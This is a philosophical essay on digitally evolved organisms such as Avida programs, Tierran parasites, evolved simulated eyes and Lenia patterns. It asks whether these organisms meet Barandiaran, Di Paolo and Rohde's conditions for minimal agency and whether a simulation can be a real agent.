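# Agency and Moral Agency in Artificial Organisms That Evolve in Simulation

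## How organisms evolve inside a computer

Digital evolution is the study of digital organisms, which are computer programs, or simulated bodies controlled by programs, that reproduce with small random changes and compete to keep reproducing. Biologists use it to run experiments that would take far too long with living things, and engineers use it to search for designs. A person writes the first ancestor and the rules of its world, but nobody writes the behaviour of its descendants, which can be hundreds of mutations removed from that ancestor. This is why philosophers are interested in whether digital organisms might be agents.

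Natural selection requires three conditions, in a computer as anywhere else: individuals must differ from one another (variation), offspring must resemble their parents, including in these differences (inheritance), and some of the differences must affect how many offspring an individual leaves (selection). When all three hold, variants that reproduce faster crowd out slower ones, and small improvements accumulate over many generations. None of these conditions requires DNA. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) take a version of them from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that evolution occurs wherever the conditions are met. Some researchers add that a program that meets them contains real evolution, not a simulation of it, but that claim needs a separate argument.

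### The life of an Avida organism

A group at Caltech built Avida in 1993, according to *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life*, and the system became the most widely used platform for work on digital organisms. The details below apply to the version that Lenski and colleagues ran.

The genome of an Avida organism is a circular list of instructions, each drawn from a set of 26. Every organism has its own simulated processor, with a few small stores for strings of 32 zeros and ones. The processor works through the list one instruction at a time, sometimes jumping to another place in it. The researchers wrote the first ancestor by hand. Of its 50 instructions, 15 copy the organism and the other 35 are blanks that do nothing when executed. Mutations can turn these blanks into something useful.

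To reproduce, an organism must allocate memory for a daughter, then copy its genome into that memory, then split the new memory from the old (*Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, 2015). The organism copies its genome one instruction at a time, and Avida deliberately introduces errors. Each copied instruction has a 0.25% chance of changing into another instruction, and each copied genome has a 5% chance of losing one instruction and a 5% chance of gaining one. For the ancestor, this produces an average of 0.225 mutations per birth. Most mutations are harmful or have no effect.

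The population lives on a grid with room for 3,600 organisms. A newborn lands at random in one of the eight cells around its parent, or in the parent's own cell, and any organism already there dies. The offspring of neighbours therefore tend to replace an organism that reproduces slowly.

An organism's speed depends on its energy, which in Avida means processor time. Executing one instruction uses one unit, and the ancestor uses 189 units to produce one offspring. Each organism receives energy in proportion to the length of its genome. The world also supplies strings of zeros and ones as inputs, and if an organism outputs the correct answer for one of nine logic functions, the energy it receives is multiplied by a fixed factor. NOT, which flips every bit, doubles it, and EQU, the hardest function, multiplies it by 32. An output with even one wrong bit out of 32 brings no extra energy, and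 neither does computing the same function a second time.

Lenski and colleagues define an organism's fitness as its rate of energy income divided by the energy it needs to reproduce. Because income is proportional to genome length times the product of the rewards (the organism's "merit"), this works out as:

fitness = merit × (genome length ÷ energy per offspring)

The ancestor computes nothing, so its merit is 1 and its fitness is 50 ÷ 189, or about 0.26. A mutant can improve on that by copying itself more efficiently or by earning a reward, and the rewards soon have by far the larger effect. Rewards multiply, so an organism that performs all nine functions has a merit of 2 to the power of 25, more than 33 million.

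### The experiment on EQU

EQU compares two strings and puts a 1 wherever they agree. Take the short strings X = 1100 and Y = 1010. They agree in the first and last places, so the answer is 1001. An Avida organism has to build this out of the only logic instruction in its repertoire, nand, which returns 0 where both inputs are 1 and returns 1 everywhere else. One way to do it takes five steps:

- X nand Y gives 0111
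- X nand 0111 gives 1011
- Y nand 0111 gives 1101
- 1011 nand 1101 gives 0110
- 0110 nand 0110 gives 1001

An exhaustive search confirmed that EQU requires at least five logic steps. The organism also has to fetch inputs, move strings between stores and output the result. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write themselves took 19 instructions, and it could not reproduce.

Lenski, Ofria, Pennock and Adami tested whether random mutation and selection could produce EQU, the most complex of the nine functions. They started 50 populations from identical ancestors, rewarded all nine functions, and let each population run for nearly 16,000 ancestral generations. EQU evolved in 23 of the 50. They then ran another 50 populations with a reward only for EQU. It evolved in none of them, even though these populations tried more genotypes on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million). In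 a third set of runs, the team withheld the reward for one or two of the simpler functions, in all 36 possible combinations, with ten populations for each. EQU evolved in 124 of these 360 populations, and at least once under each combination. The populations therefore needed rewards for some simpler functions to evolve EQU, but did not need the reward for any particular one.

Because the computer keeps a complete record, the researchers could also follow one line of descent mutation by mutation. EQU first appeared at the 111th step. The mutation just before it had knocked out the organism's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half, and only two individuals ever had the resulting genome. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the first organism that could perform EQU, EQU vanished, which showed that it depended on the harmful mutation. In that organism, 35 of the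 60 instructions were needed for EQU.

Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that rewarding the simpler functions biased the experiment. They answered that evolutionary theory requires this, since it holds that complex features evolve from simpler ones that were already useful. This seems to me a fair reply about the origin of complex features, or at least one that is hard to fault. The objection still has some force for questions about agency, because the experimenters chose which functions to reward. Of the 23 mutations that first produced EQU, 20 would have been harmful if EQU had not been rewarded.

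### Tierra, a world without prizes

Avida grew out of an earlier system, Tierra, that offered no rewards. In the 1980s and early 1990s, several people had the idea of releasing self-copying programs into a computer's memory. In one early attempt, the programs kept overwriting their neighbours and the populations soon died. Tierra, which Ray (1991) described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, avoids this by giving each creature a block of memory that only it can write to. Other creatures can still read the code in that block and even execute it.

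The ancestor Ray wrote for Tierra was 80 instructions long and only copied itself. Tierra gives each creature a slice of processor time in turn. When the memory is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper begins to remove creatures, roughly the oldest first, though creatures whose code generates many errors move up the queue. Random bit flips mutate the code, and Tierra doesn't score the creatures or set them a task.

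Parasites appeared within the first few million instructions of a run, and Ray traced them to a one-bit mutation. The ancestor finds its own parts by searching for short marker patterns, one of which shows where its copying routine begins. If a mutation flips one particular bit in that marker, it becomes identical to the marker for the end of the creature. The mutant then measures itself as 45 instructions long instead of 80 and copies only those 45 into its daughter, which is born without a copying routine. The daughter cannot reproduce alone, but if a complete creature lies near enough in memory, the daughter finds and runs that neighbour's copying routine. The host loses nothing directly, but it now has a smaller and faster competitor.

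Creatures of 79 instructions that resisted the parasites evolved next, followed by parasites that got around the resistance. Ray also found hyper-parasites. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine keeps control of the parasite's processor and resets it to make copies of the hyper-parasite from then on. Parasites went extinct in communities with hyper-parasites. These communities later produced creatures that could reproduce only in groups, and then cheaters that invaded the groups. Ray did not design any of these ways of life, and he uses words such as "cheater" to label patterns of execution, not to make claims about motives.

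### Simulated bodies and the evolution of eyes

Other digital organisms have bodies. Typically, the genome describes a neural network (a set of connected, simple simulated neurons) that steers the body through a simulated space, and the experimenter scores what the body does. In *Evolution and Analysis of Embodied Spiking Neural Networks Reveals Task-Specific Clusters* (2017), the body is a disc that two opposed motors push left or right while objects fall from above. The disc senses the objects with seven rays. When a ray meets an object, it sends a signal to a sensory neuron, and the signal is stronger the nearer the object is. The task, which comes from earlier experiments, is to catch objects of one shape and avoid those of another.

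*What if eye...?*, published in *Science Advances* in December 2025, is a much larger study of this type, from MIT and Lund University among others. Tiwary, Young and colleagues let the eyes evolve too, and set three tasks. In Navigation, the agent had to get through a maze quickly without hitting the walls. In Detection, it had to reach "food" and avoid "poison", which were both spheres and differed only in the rotation of their surface pattern. Tracking was Detection with moving objects. The first agents had a single eye with one light receptor, and mutations could add receptors, add eyes or change the position of the eyes on the body.

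The researchers compared the shapes of eyes that evolved for two tasks, Navigation and Detection, and found them very different. After 50 generations, most Navigation agents had seven small eyes spread widely around the body, with four receptors each. Tiwary and colleagues liken these to the "eyelets" of strepsipterans, a group of parasitic insects, and explicitly not to typical compound eyes, in which each unit contributes a single point of the image. Detection agents ended up with two forward-facing camera-type eyes with 225 receptors each.

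In a further experiment, the researchers kept the Detection eyes and let only the pupil vary. The pupil shrank almost to a pinhole, which made the image sharper but darker. At generation 30 the researchers allowed mutations in an optical element that could bend light. Performance dipped at first, but over the following generations lenses formed and the pupils widened again.

Lund University announced that the artificial organisms had developed functioning vision "on their own". Nobody designed the form of the eyes, but Tiwary and colleagues chose what the eyes were for, writing that they "code the desired function through fitness". In the Detection task, an agent gained 10 points for reaching food, lost 10 for touching poison and lost 2 for hitting a wall. Agents inherited only the design of their eyes and, in principle, the size and memory of their network. Each new agent began with an untrained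 network and learned its task through reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward.

### Imposed and endogenous selection

Tierra and the evolved eyes lie near opposite ends of a scale from endogenous to imposed selection. Selection is *imposed* when the experimenter chooses a score or reward that determines which organisms leave offspring. It is *endogenous* when what persists depends only on survival and copying inside the simulated world. Ray complained that in most evolutionary simulations the genome is passive data that the simulator scores and copies, so that organisms "are not free to invent their own fitness functions".

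Even in Tierra, Ray's design choices influence evolution. He set the rule for sharing processor time, which can favour large or small creatures. The reaper also delays killing creatures that succeed at two difficult instructions. But these rules are conditions of life in Tierra, much as gravity is in our world, and neither specifies what a creature should achieve.

Avida mixes the two kinds. Its organisms copy themselves and compete for space and time, as Tierra's do, but they also earn bonuses for computations that affect them only through the bonus. *Evolution of genetic organization in digital organisms* describes the population as adapting both to an intrinsic criterion, self-reproduction, and to an external one that the researcher provides. *Creativity in Evolution* instead lists Avida with Tierra among the systems that have no high-level goal. Both descriptions can be right, because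 a researcher can turn the rewards off, so the classification depends on the experiment as well as the software. Avida is close to Tierra when no function is rewarded, and some way towards the evolved eyes when EQU earns a thirty-two-fold reward.

Channon and Damper argued in *Towards the evolutionary emergence of increasingly complex advantageous behaviours* that artificial selection could never keep producing new behaviour indefinitely. They built Geb, a world of simple virtual organisms with neural networks, where selection arises from the organisms' interactions with one another.

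### Has any system reached open-ended evolution?

Channon and Damper wanted open-ended evolution, meaning evolution that keeps producing new kinds of adaptation and does not settle into a final state. The biosphere is the model for this. Ray believed that Tierra had already achieved it, but according to *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, both Tierra and Avida produce a rich diversity of organisms at first and then "ultimately peter out".

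Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as open-ended evolution. Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019) report in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* that a workshop on the subject found several kinds of open-endedness and no single test. They list four kinds, in which evolution keeps producing interesting new entities and interactions, improvements in the capacity to evolve, major transitions (in which separate reproducers merge into a larger one, as cells did in forming bodies), or new meanings. They admit that "interesting" is vague and subjective, but they cannot drop it, because one very simple model they discuss endlessly produces new entities that are statistically much the same.

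Channon reports in *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb* that Geb was the first artificial system to pass a formal test of how much evolutionary novelty persists and accumulates, and the only one to pass a stricter version. He also found that the most complex individual keeps getting more complex as the world and the maximum network size grow together, but only logarithmically, so each doubling adds about the same small amount. Five years later, in his *Editorial Introduction* to a journal issue on the topic, Channon (2024) named faster growth of complexity as the most significant remaining challenge.

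Horiguchi and Sayama (2026) make the most recent claim of continuous adaptation and unbounded growth of complexity, for the latest version of *Hash Chemistry*. In their models, a fixed mathematical function gives an arbitrary score to a pattern of any size, and when two patterns compete, the one with the higher score copies itself over the other. Large patterns vastly outnumber small ones, so a better pattern is nearly always available at the next size up. However, their comparison of settings ran for 2,000 steps on a grid 100 cells wide, so "unbounded" is an extrapolation. The source of selection is also in question. Packard and colleagues had classed the original model as one with an externally defined fitness. Horiguchi and Sayama reply that score and reproductive success can diverge, since the population's average score falls once patterns crowd together and interfere with one another.

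As of 2026, Geb has passed a demanding statistical test and a few other systems also have some claim to open-endedness, but no artificial system has shown anything like the inventiveness of life on Earth. Settling the question would require an agreed definition of open-endedness, and according to *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026), there is still no rigorous one.

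Even without open-endedness, these organisms copy themselves, exploit one another's code and steer towards food. It is natural to describe all this as action, but is a digital organism an agent, or only a process that looks like one from outside? A second question is whether it could be a moral agent, a being whose acts are right or wrong and which others can hold responsible for them. Being an agent is not enough to make something a moral agent. A spider, for example, presumably acts when it catches a fly, but nobody thinks it has done wrong.

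## What makes something an agent at all

Philosophers of action usually start from people who act on purpose. Donald Davidson held that an agent must have beliefs, desires and intentions, and that only beings with language can have these (Tomczyk, *I Act Therefore I Live?*, 2024). On that view, neither a spider nor an Avida organism ever acts. In *Agency* (2026), Pacherie points out that starting from intentional action makes it difficult to give a positive account of simpler agency, and she asks what conditions simple behaviour must meet to be agency at all. Those conditions would define minimal agency without assuming beliefs, language or consciousness.

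Computer scientists have tended to define agents too broadly. In their standard textbook on artificial intelligence, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, which includes a thermostat. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde object that such definitions rely on words like "perceiving" and "acting", which need explaining as much as "agent" does. Their definition avoids these words, and researchers who study artificial organisms still refer to it.

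### Three conditions

Barandiaran and his co-authors begin by describing an agent as a system "doing something by itself according to certain goals or norms" in some environment, which few people would dispute. They then turn each part of this description into a condition for agency.

The system has to be an individual, which means that it marks itself off from its surroundings without needing an observer. A gas in a container fails, because only the container holds it together. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues also argue that if every individual needed an observer to pick it out, the observer would need another observer, without end. This regress shows that some individuals must define themselves, but not that every agent must, so the support for the condition comes from the examples.

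Interactional asymmetry, the next condition, means that the system is itself a source of what happens between it and its environment. This turns out to be hard to pin down. One might say that the agent supplies the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work and is still flying somewhere. One might look for statistical signs that changes in the agent come before changes outside it, but a person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it go through nearly the same physical events. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore propose that an agent *modulates* the interaction, which means that it changes the conditions under which the interaction takes place:

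- dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
- dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
- Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions on their interaction. The top two equations are symmetrical because the system and the environment each change in a way that depends on both. The last equation holds only for a limited time T and runs in one direction, from the system's state to some of the conditions, p. When the diver's leg muscles push her off the rock, they replace the condition "standing on solid ground" with "falling freely". Gravity causes nearly all of her motion after that, but the diver brought about the change in conditions. An acknowledged weakness of this account is that a modeller can often choose whether to write a quantity as a condition or as an ordinary variable, and whether the asymmetry appears may depend on that choice.

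Finally, the system has to regulate the interaction by norms of its own. The tremors of Parkinson's disease start within the person, but they serve no goal and are not usually considered actions. A norm is something a system can fail to meet, as an animal can fail to find food. The laws of nature are not norms in this sense, because a planet cannot fail to follow them. The norm must also come from the system's own organisation, not from an observer's judgement of how well it is doing. At this basic level, Barandiaran and colleagues use "norm" and "goal" interchangeably.

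They argue that all three conditions are necessary because familiar examples lacking just one of them are not agents. A kitten whose mother warms it is an individual, and the warmth meets its needs, but the mother controls the interaction. Similarly, a cell may benefit when sugar or water enters it by passive osmosis, but the cell does nothing to make this happen. The person with tremors lacks only the norm. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions. Individuality comes first because activity and norms must belong to something. They defend the claim that nothing else is needed only by saying that they find it very difficult to conceive of a system that meets the three conditions and is not an agent, an argument that depends on their ability to imagine counterexamples.

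### The protocell and the general definition

Their model of the simplest agent is a protocell, a precursor of the living cell. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, gives a schematic version with three reactions, where F is food, W is waste and M is a membrane molecule:

- A → B + W
- B → C + M
- C + F → 2A

Each A becomes a B and gives off waste. B becomes C and releases a membrane molecule, M, and C combines with food to make two new As, which restart the cycle. The M molecules form a membrane around the reactions. If B yields too little M, the membrane disintegrates. If the membrane lets food in too fast, the cell bursts, and if too slowly, the cycle runs down. What counts as too fast or too slow depends on what the network needs to continue, not on an observer's opinion.

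So far the protocell is an individual with norms, but it doesn't act. For Barandiaran, it begins to act when it controls its interactions with its environment, for example when its membrane adjusts the inflow of food and the outflow of waste. Swimming towards richer food is a more obvious case.

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde generalise from this. In their full definition, a system is an agent, with respect to a particular interaction with its environment, if and only if it does two things:

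- It forms a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, and in which any process would tend to run down if something cut it off from the rest. The network as a whole also depends on conditions in the environment.
- It modulates the interaction adaptively, which means that the change it makes helps to maintain some of the processes that constitute it.

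The network supplies the individual, and the ways in which the network can break down supply the norms. Adaptive modulation supplies the asymmetry.

The processes in this definition need not be chemical. They could be patterns of brain activity or social habits, and Barandiaran and colleagues explicitly deny that agency requires life. They hold that being alive is enough for agency whenever the organism has to regulate its interactions, but that other things might qualify too. Tomczyk agrees, and expects that an artificial autonomous system, if anyone ever creates one, would function just like a living organism without being biologically alive.

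The 2025 restatement keeps the three conditions but ties them more closely to physics. Barandiaran now describes genuine agents as organisations that sustain themselves far from thermodynamic equilibrium, which means they need a continuous flow of energy or matter to avoid decay. This excludes rocks and crystals, which persist without such a flow. Tornadoes and Bénard cells (the regular convection currents that form in a layer of liquid heated from below) do need one, but he denies that they are full agents because they cannot do anything to preserve themselves when the weather changes or the heat stops. He also argues that they have no real organisation, because every molecule contributes to the pattern in much the same way, whereas the parts of a protocell do different jobs. A digital organism could more easily satisfy the 2009 definition, which requires only that its processes would run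 down in isolation.

### How four artificial systems fare

The table applies the 2009 conditions to a glider (a small moving pattern in the Game of Life), an Avida organism, an evolved neural network that steers a simulated body, and a self-maintaining pattern in Lenia, a relative of the Game of Life. People who accept the definition could still disagree with several of these judgments.

| System | Marks itself off from its surroundings | Is a source of the interaction | Regulates it by its own norms |
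|---|---|---|---|
| Glider | Meets | Fails | Disputed |
| Avida organism | Disputed | Meets | Disputed |
| Evolved neural controller | Fails | Disputed | Fails |
| Lenia pattern | Meets | Disputed | Disputed |

### The glider

The Game of Life is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells, each on or off, that all update at once by the same local rule. An on cell stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, an off cell turns on if exactly three are, and every other cell is off at the next step. A glider is a pattern of five on cells that returns to its original shape every four steps, shifted one cell diagonally.

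Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, treated the glider as a self-producing system in *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004). The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called self-production autopoiesis, meaning that a system makes and maintains the parts and boundary that constitute it. The glider plausibly fits this definition because it keeps replacing its cells as it moves, switching cells on ahead of it and off behind it, and an on cell without neighbours goes off at the next step. Gliders can also form without anyone drawing them. In *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, Beer tracked the density of gliders over time in grids that started out random, and explained it by how gliders form, persist and break up.

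The glider falls short on asymmetry. In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, Beer divided the disturbances a glider can receive from its immediate surroundings into those that destroy it and those it survives. According to *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (Cool, Hartl and colleagues, 2026), he classified all 2^24 of them, nearly 17 million. A surviving glider may change its form, handedness or direction. These changes affect what it runs into next, but the environment affects the glider in just the same way. *Bittorio revisited* (Beer, 2019) treats the glider and its environment symmetrically, representing both with the same kind of graph and deriving the glider's possible "lives" from the constraints that each puts on the other.

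The glider has something like a norm. Beer used the glider's own organisation to derive the limits within which it can continue to exist, whereas earlier work had assumed that the observer already knew them. Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, use the glider to illustrate three kinds of fragility (systemic, processual and thermodynamic). But the glider does not seem to regulate itself by its limits, since it shows no sign of steering away from what would destroy it. Few other patterns in the Game of Life would do better. Cika, Cohen and colleagues, in *Resilient Life*, disturbed a large number of self-maintaining patterns and found that the ability to recover was rare.

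### Avida organisms and evolved controllers

An Avida organism looks much more like an agent than a glider does, yet its individuality is less certain. Its instructions depend on one another to make a copy, but not to stay in existence. In the version that Lenski and colleagues ran, mutations occur when an organism copies itself, so an organism that stopped working would keep its genome intact until a neighbour's offspring overwrote it, whereas a protocell that stopped working would fall apart. Because Avida organisms do get overwritten, a genome lasts only if something keeps copying it, but this makes the lineage self-maintaining rather than the organism. Some philosophers object more generally that code cannot produce itself.

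The organism does better on asymmetry because it copies itself and, when it earns a reward, multiplies its own energy supply. The increase in energy changes the conditions of its interaction with its world, as the third equation describes.

Whether the norm belongs to the organism is harder to settle. Barandiaran and colleagues exclude systems that satisfy only norms imposed from outside, such as optimising an externally fixed function. The reward for EQU looks like a clear case. But they also want the agent to "benefit" or "suffer" from its actions in a way that matters for its continued activity, and an organism that computes EQU does get more processor time. With the rewards switched off, the only standard left for the organism is to copy itself before something overwrites it. Nobody scores the organism on that, but meeting the standard does nothing to repair or preserve the organism itself.

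Evolved controllers have the opposite combination of properties from the glider. The disc that catches falling objects moves itself, which changes what its sensors receive. But its designers gave it a body that never wears out. Catching the right object doesn't keep the disc in existence, and missing it does no damage. The score affects only which genomes the experimenter's program copies. In his 2025 paper, Barandiaran takes a similar view of robots, which need human agents for their design and continued existence.

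A controller may not even meet the asymmetry condition. In a footnote, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde require the modulation to come from the system as a whole, not from a subsystem in charge of regulation. A neural network that steers an organism seems to be such a subsystem. Taken strictly, though, the requirement also casts doubt on animal reflexes, and Barandiaran and his colleagues admit that they don't know how to treat those.

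However, the individual need not be the body. Barandiaran and colleagues suggest that behaviour can have an organisation of its own to maintain, such as a habit, and that robot models could explore this. In one simulation that takes up the idea, a changeable medium links a simple robot's sensors to its motors, and self-sustaining patterns of sensing and moving emerge. Some of these patterns can also adapt to changes in the environment in ways that help them last, so they arguably count as individuals under the 2009 definition. The agent would then be something like a habit carried by the robot.

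A separate question is how far such a pattern regulates itself by its own norm. For comparison, some bacteria swim towards food by a mechanism that works regardless of the state of their metabolism, while in others the metabolism affects the swimming. Regulation by the organism's own norm is much easier to see in the second group.

### Self-maintaining patterns in Lenia

Lenia is a continuous version of the Game of Life, which Bert Chan introduced in 2019. Each cell has a value between 0 and 1. At every step the program computes a weighted average of the values around the cell, and a growth function turns this average into an increase or a decrease:

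new value = old value + step size × growth(weighted average), cut off at 0 and 1

Under some rules, compact patterns form that travel while keeping their shape. They tend to be fragile, and many that Chan found die when they hit an obstacle. Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search*, looked for tougher ones. They added a second layer to the grid, containing obstacles that destroy any growth that enters them. Then they searched for combinations of a rule and a starting pattern that produce "sensorimotor agents", which move around, react to obstacles and stay in one piece.

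Their search program repeatedly picks a target position on the grid and retrieves the stored combination that has come closest to it. In four rounds out of five, it mutates this combination at random. It then uses gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments that each reduce the error, to bring the pattern as close as possible to the target after 50 steps. The targets gradually move further away and into the area with obstacles. This is a kind of mutation and selection, but the program imposes the selection, and the physics of the world varies as well as the creature.

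Ten runs of the search produced 1,600 combinations, 486 of which generated moving patterns. Hamon and colleagues tested each of these patterns 50 times for 2,000 steps in a grid with 24 obstacles, and 261 survived more than 95% of their tests. A random search using the same amount of computation tried 117,000 combinations but found only 30 moving patterns, 20 of which passed the same threshold. The best patterns also coped with walls and dead ends that were absent from the search, though fast-moving obstacles often killed them.

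These patterns have a good claim to individuality, because several kinds keep their separate shapes when two patterns with the same rule meet. The rule doesn't define the patterns, and it is the same in every cell, inside and outside them. The patterns have no sensors. When an obstacle dents a pattern, the pattern regrows in a different direction. A pattern also turned when the researchers cut a piece out of it by hand, which suggests that the deformation itself produces the turn.

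This doesn't show that the patterns meet the other two conditions. In this study, a "sensorimotor agent" is a moving pattern that passes the obstacle test, a measure of toughness, more than 95% of the time. Hamon and colleagues acknowledge that several of their analyses are empirical estimates or subjective, and that future work should apply more formal definitions of agency. *Flow-Lenia* (2025), by contrast, likens Lenia creatures directly to living agents and credits them with "constitutive autonomy", meaning that they form and maintain themselves and show some functional behaviour. In the Flow-Lenia system, total matter stays constant and several species can compete for it in one grid, so selection could become endogenous.

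The best evidence on asymmetry and norms comes from Cool and colleagues, who placed four patterns from Chan's catalogue in worlds with blind regions. A cell near such a region gets no information from it and relies more heavily on the information that remains. The researchers started each pattern in 360 directions in each of ten environments. Three of the four tended to turn away from the blind regions, often before any part of their body had entered one, while the fourth, S1s, died. The most capable, Orbium, began to rotate left when it met a region on its front right.

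To find out why, the team put a tiny blind patch at every point of each pattern's body in turn. Large changes of direction happened only after long recoveries in which the pattern became badly distorted, and the spots that triggered them lay next to spots where a patch was lethal. Cool and colleagues propose that a pattern has to regain its shape to survive but can do so facing any direction, so a disturbance that nearly destroys it may leave it intact but pointing somewhere else. They suggest that its goal, if it has one, is to persist as a recognisable pattern.

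Taken literally, the 2009 definition seems to count this as adaptive modulation. Orbium's turn changes what it will meet next, and this helps maintain the processes that constitute it. The definition concerns only how a system works now, so the turn's history shouldn't matter, even if a sceptic calls the turn a side effect of recovery. Cool and colleagues say that nobody designed the avoidance, that it did not evolve, and that patterns could have tended to turn towards a blind region instead of away from it. The more serious doubt is whether the pattern is a source of the change at all, since a single rule governs both the pattern and its surroundings. The answer again depends on how a modeller treats Orbium's heading. If she treats it as a condition on the interaction, Orbium modulates the interaction, and if she treats it as one more variable, there is only mutual influence.

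### Who draws the boundary?

Tomczyk states that artificial systems have no authentic boundaries, because their designers always decide what counts as one individual. This fits Tierra, with its protected blocks of memory, and Avida, where the software assigns each organism its place. It doesn't fit gliders or Lenia patterns, whose outlines the rules don't specify. Researchers do need a criterion to detect a Lenia pattern (Cool and colleagues compared each state with a profile they computed from 5,400 snapshots), but the pattern is already there before they apply it.

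A Tierran creature's memory protection doesn't depend on its own processes. A creature that did nothing would keep its protected block until the reaper removed it. One could argue that all organisms rely on a physics they didn't make, since a cell doesn't create the forces that hold its membrane together. But a cell does have to maintain the membrane, which decays after the cell dies because nothing replaces its molecules.

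The definition also lets us draw the line between an individual and its environment by asking which processes depend on which, ignoring the memory blocks. A Tierran parasite needs its host's copying routine, but the host doesn't need the parasite, so the host counts as part of the parasite's environment. The creatures that Ray found reproducing only in groups do need one another. If copying is the process that matters, the whole group is the individual, even though the software protects each member separately.

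### Acts that do not sustain the agent

Suppose a woman runs into a burning house to save a stranger's child, knowing that she will die. The rescue is clearly an action, but it doesn't seem to maintain any of the processes that constitute her. Since the definition judges agency one interaction at a time, it seems to imply that she is not an agent when she rescues the child.

Barandiaran and colleagues offer a partial answer. They allow norms that are not directly about survival, such as keeping up a habit or preserving psychological stability. Perhaps the woman could not have stood by and remained the person she was. This explanation works better for people who risk their lives than for someone who is certain to die, because her character ends when her body does. The condition would also exclude nothing if any process could count as the one that an act sustains.

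A better repair is to apply the condition to the system rather than to each act. The woman is an agent because she generally regulates her life by her own norms, and the rescue is her action because it comes from that same organisation. This doesn't strictly follow the 2009 definition, but it keeps the definition's purpose. The 2009 paper itself says that the definition covers only minimal agency and won't fit every legitimate use of the word.

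The problem is common among things that evolve, because selection favours whatever leads to more copies, whether or not the individual survives. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, but the sting protects the colony. The literal definition would therefore exclude many of the most successful evolved behaviours, in insects as well as in Avida.

### Does agency come in degrees?

The 2009 paper defines agency in all-or-nothing terms, although it accepts that norms can be stronger or weaker. According to Tomczyk, Di Paolo holds the more precise view that a system either produces itself or doesn't, but that adaptivity, the capacity to improve its situation when conditions turn bad, comes in degrees. On this view, a system could maintain itself without being an agent. S1s and Orbium fit this distinction rather well, since both keep their form in an empty world but only Orbium does much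 to keep it when something goes wrong.

Barandiaran also finds no sharp line in nature between mere patterns and organised individuals. He places large thunderstorms in between, along with the spots that form in some chemical reactions. Both have distinguishable parts that help to sustain the whole, but they are short-lived and adapt very little.

Measuring the degree of agency is a separate problem. Hamon and colleagues treat the share of disturbances that a pattern survives as a guide to its degree of agency, but a rock survives most disturbances without doing anything. Cool and colleagues think a scale might come from the mathematics of how a system returns to its usual state after a disturbance, including which of its properties can change on the way. They accept that a ball rolling back to the bottom of a bowl would then be near the low end of the scale. The systems theorist Francis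 Heylighen excludes the ball by requiring goal-directed systems to be far from equilibrium, but this also excludes Lenia, which has no obvious counterpart of energy.

A system can be strong on one condition and weak on another, so a single scale of agency may be the wrong thing to look for. The simulated animals with evolved eyes steer towards food and around poison with far more precision than Orbium shows, but only Orbium maintains its own body. The definition does not specify how much each condition counts, so it cannot be used to decide which of the two is more of an agent.

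## Whether an organism made of code can be a real agent

Even if an Avida organism or a Lenia pattern met every condition of minimal agency, a sceptic could reply that it met them only in simulation. A simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, however detailed the model, and the sceptic could argue that a program that models an agent doesn't have to contain one either.

### When a simulation is the real thing

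The rain in a weather model wets no one because it contains no water. Other things, such as calculation and chess, do not depend on a particular material. A program that simulates a clerk adding up a column of figures arrives at the actual total, so its simulated calculation is a calculation. Two programs that play chess against each other are also playing real chess. Both activities depend on how their steps relate to one another, and those steps can take place in a brain, on paper or in a chip.

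Robert Pennock, a philosopher and co-author of the EQU experiment, argued in *Models, simulations, instantiations, and evidence* (2007) that digital evolution is, in one sense, an instance of evolution itself. The reasoning behind this conclusion has four steps:

- Some properties depend only on a system's organisation, so anything with that organisation really has them.
- Evolution by natural selection is one of these properties, since it requires only variation, inheritance and selection.
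- Populations of digital organisms have all three.
- Digital evolution is therefore real evolution.

The claim about digital populations needs some defence, because many programs about evolution contain no evolution. Suppose that a fraction p of a population carries a variant, and that each carrier leaves a offspring while each non-carrier leaves b. A biologist can calculate the fraction in the next generation:

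new p = (p × a) ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

If 10% of a population carry a variant that doubles their offspring, the variant's share in the next generation is 0.2 ÷ 1.1, or about 18%. A program that repeats this calculation only simulates evolution. It stores a number that represents a population, but it contains no variants and copies nothing. In a full Avida grid, by contrast, 10% of the population is 360 separate genomes, each in its own part of memory. When an organism's offspring replaces a neighbour, the neighbour's genome disappears from memory.

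*Exploring the Relationship between Experiences with Digital Evolution*, which discusses Avida as a teaching tool, describes the difference in terms of causes. Avida implements the causal mechanisms of evolution, and its outcomes are not predetermined. However, an ordinary computer will repeat a run exactly if it starts with the same settings and the same sequence of pseudo-random numbers, so the outcomes are open only in the sense that nobody chose them and researchers generally have to run the population to find out what happens.

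For Pennock, a system can be both a simulation and the real thing. He analyses simulation as a relation between two systems, in which one captures some relevant property of the other and always omits another. Which properties are relevant depends on the purpose, so the border between a simulation and an instance can move. Avida, for example, simulates the evolution of bacteria without their chemistry, but it is also a real case of evolution. One therefore has to ask separately whether a digital organism is a real calculator, a real replicator or a real agent, and the answers may differ.

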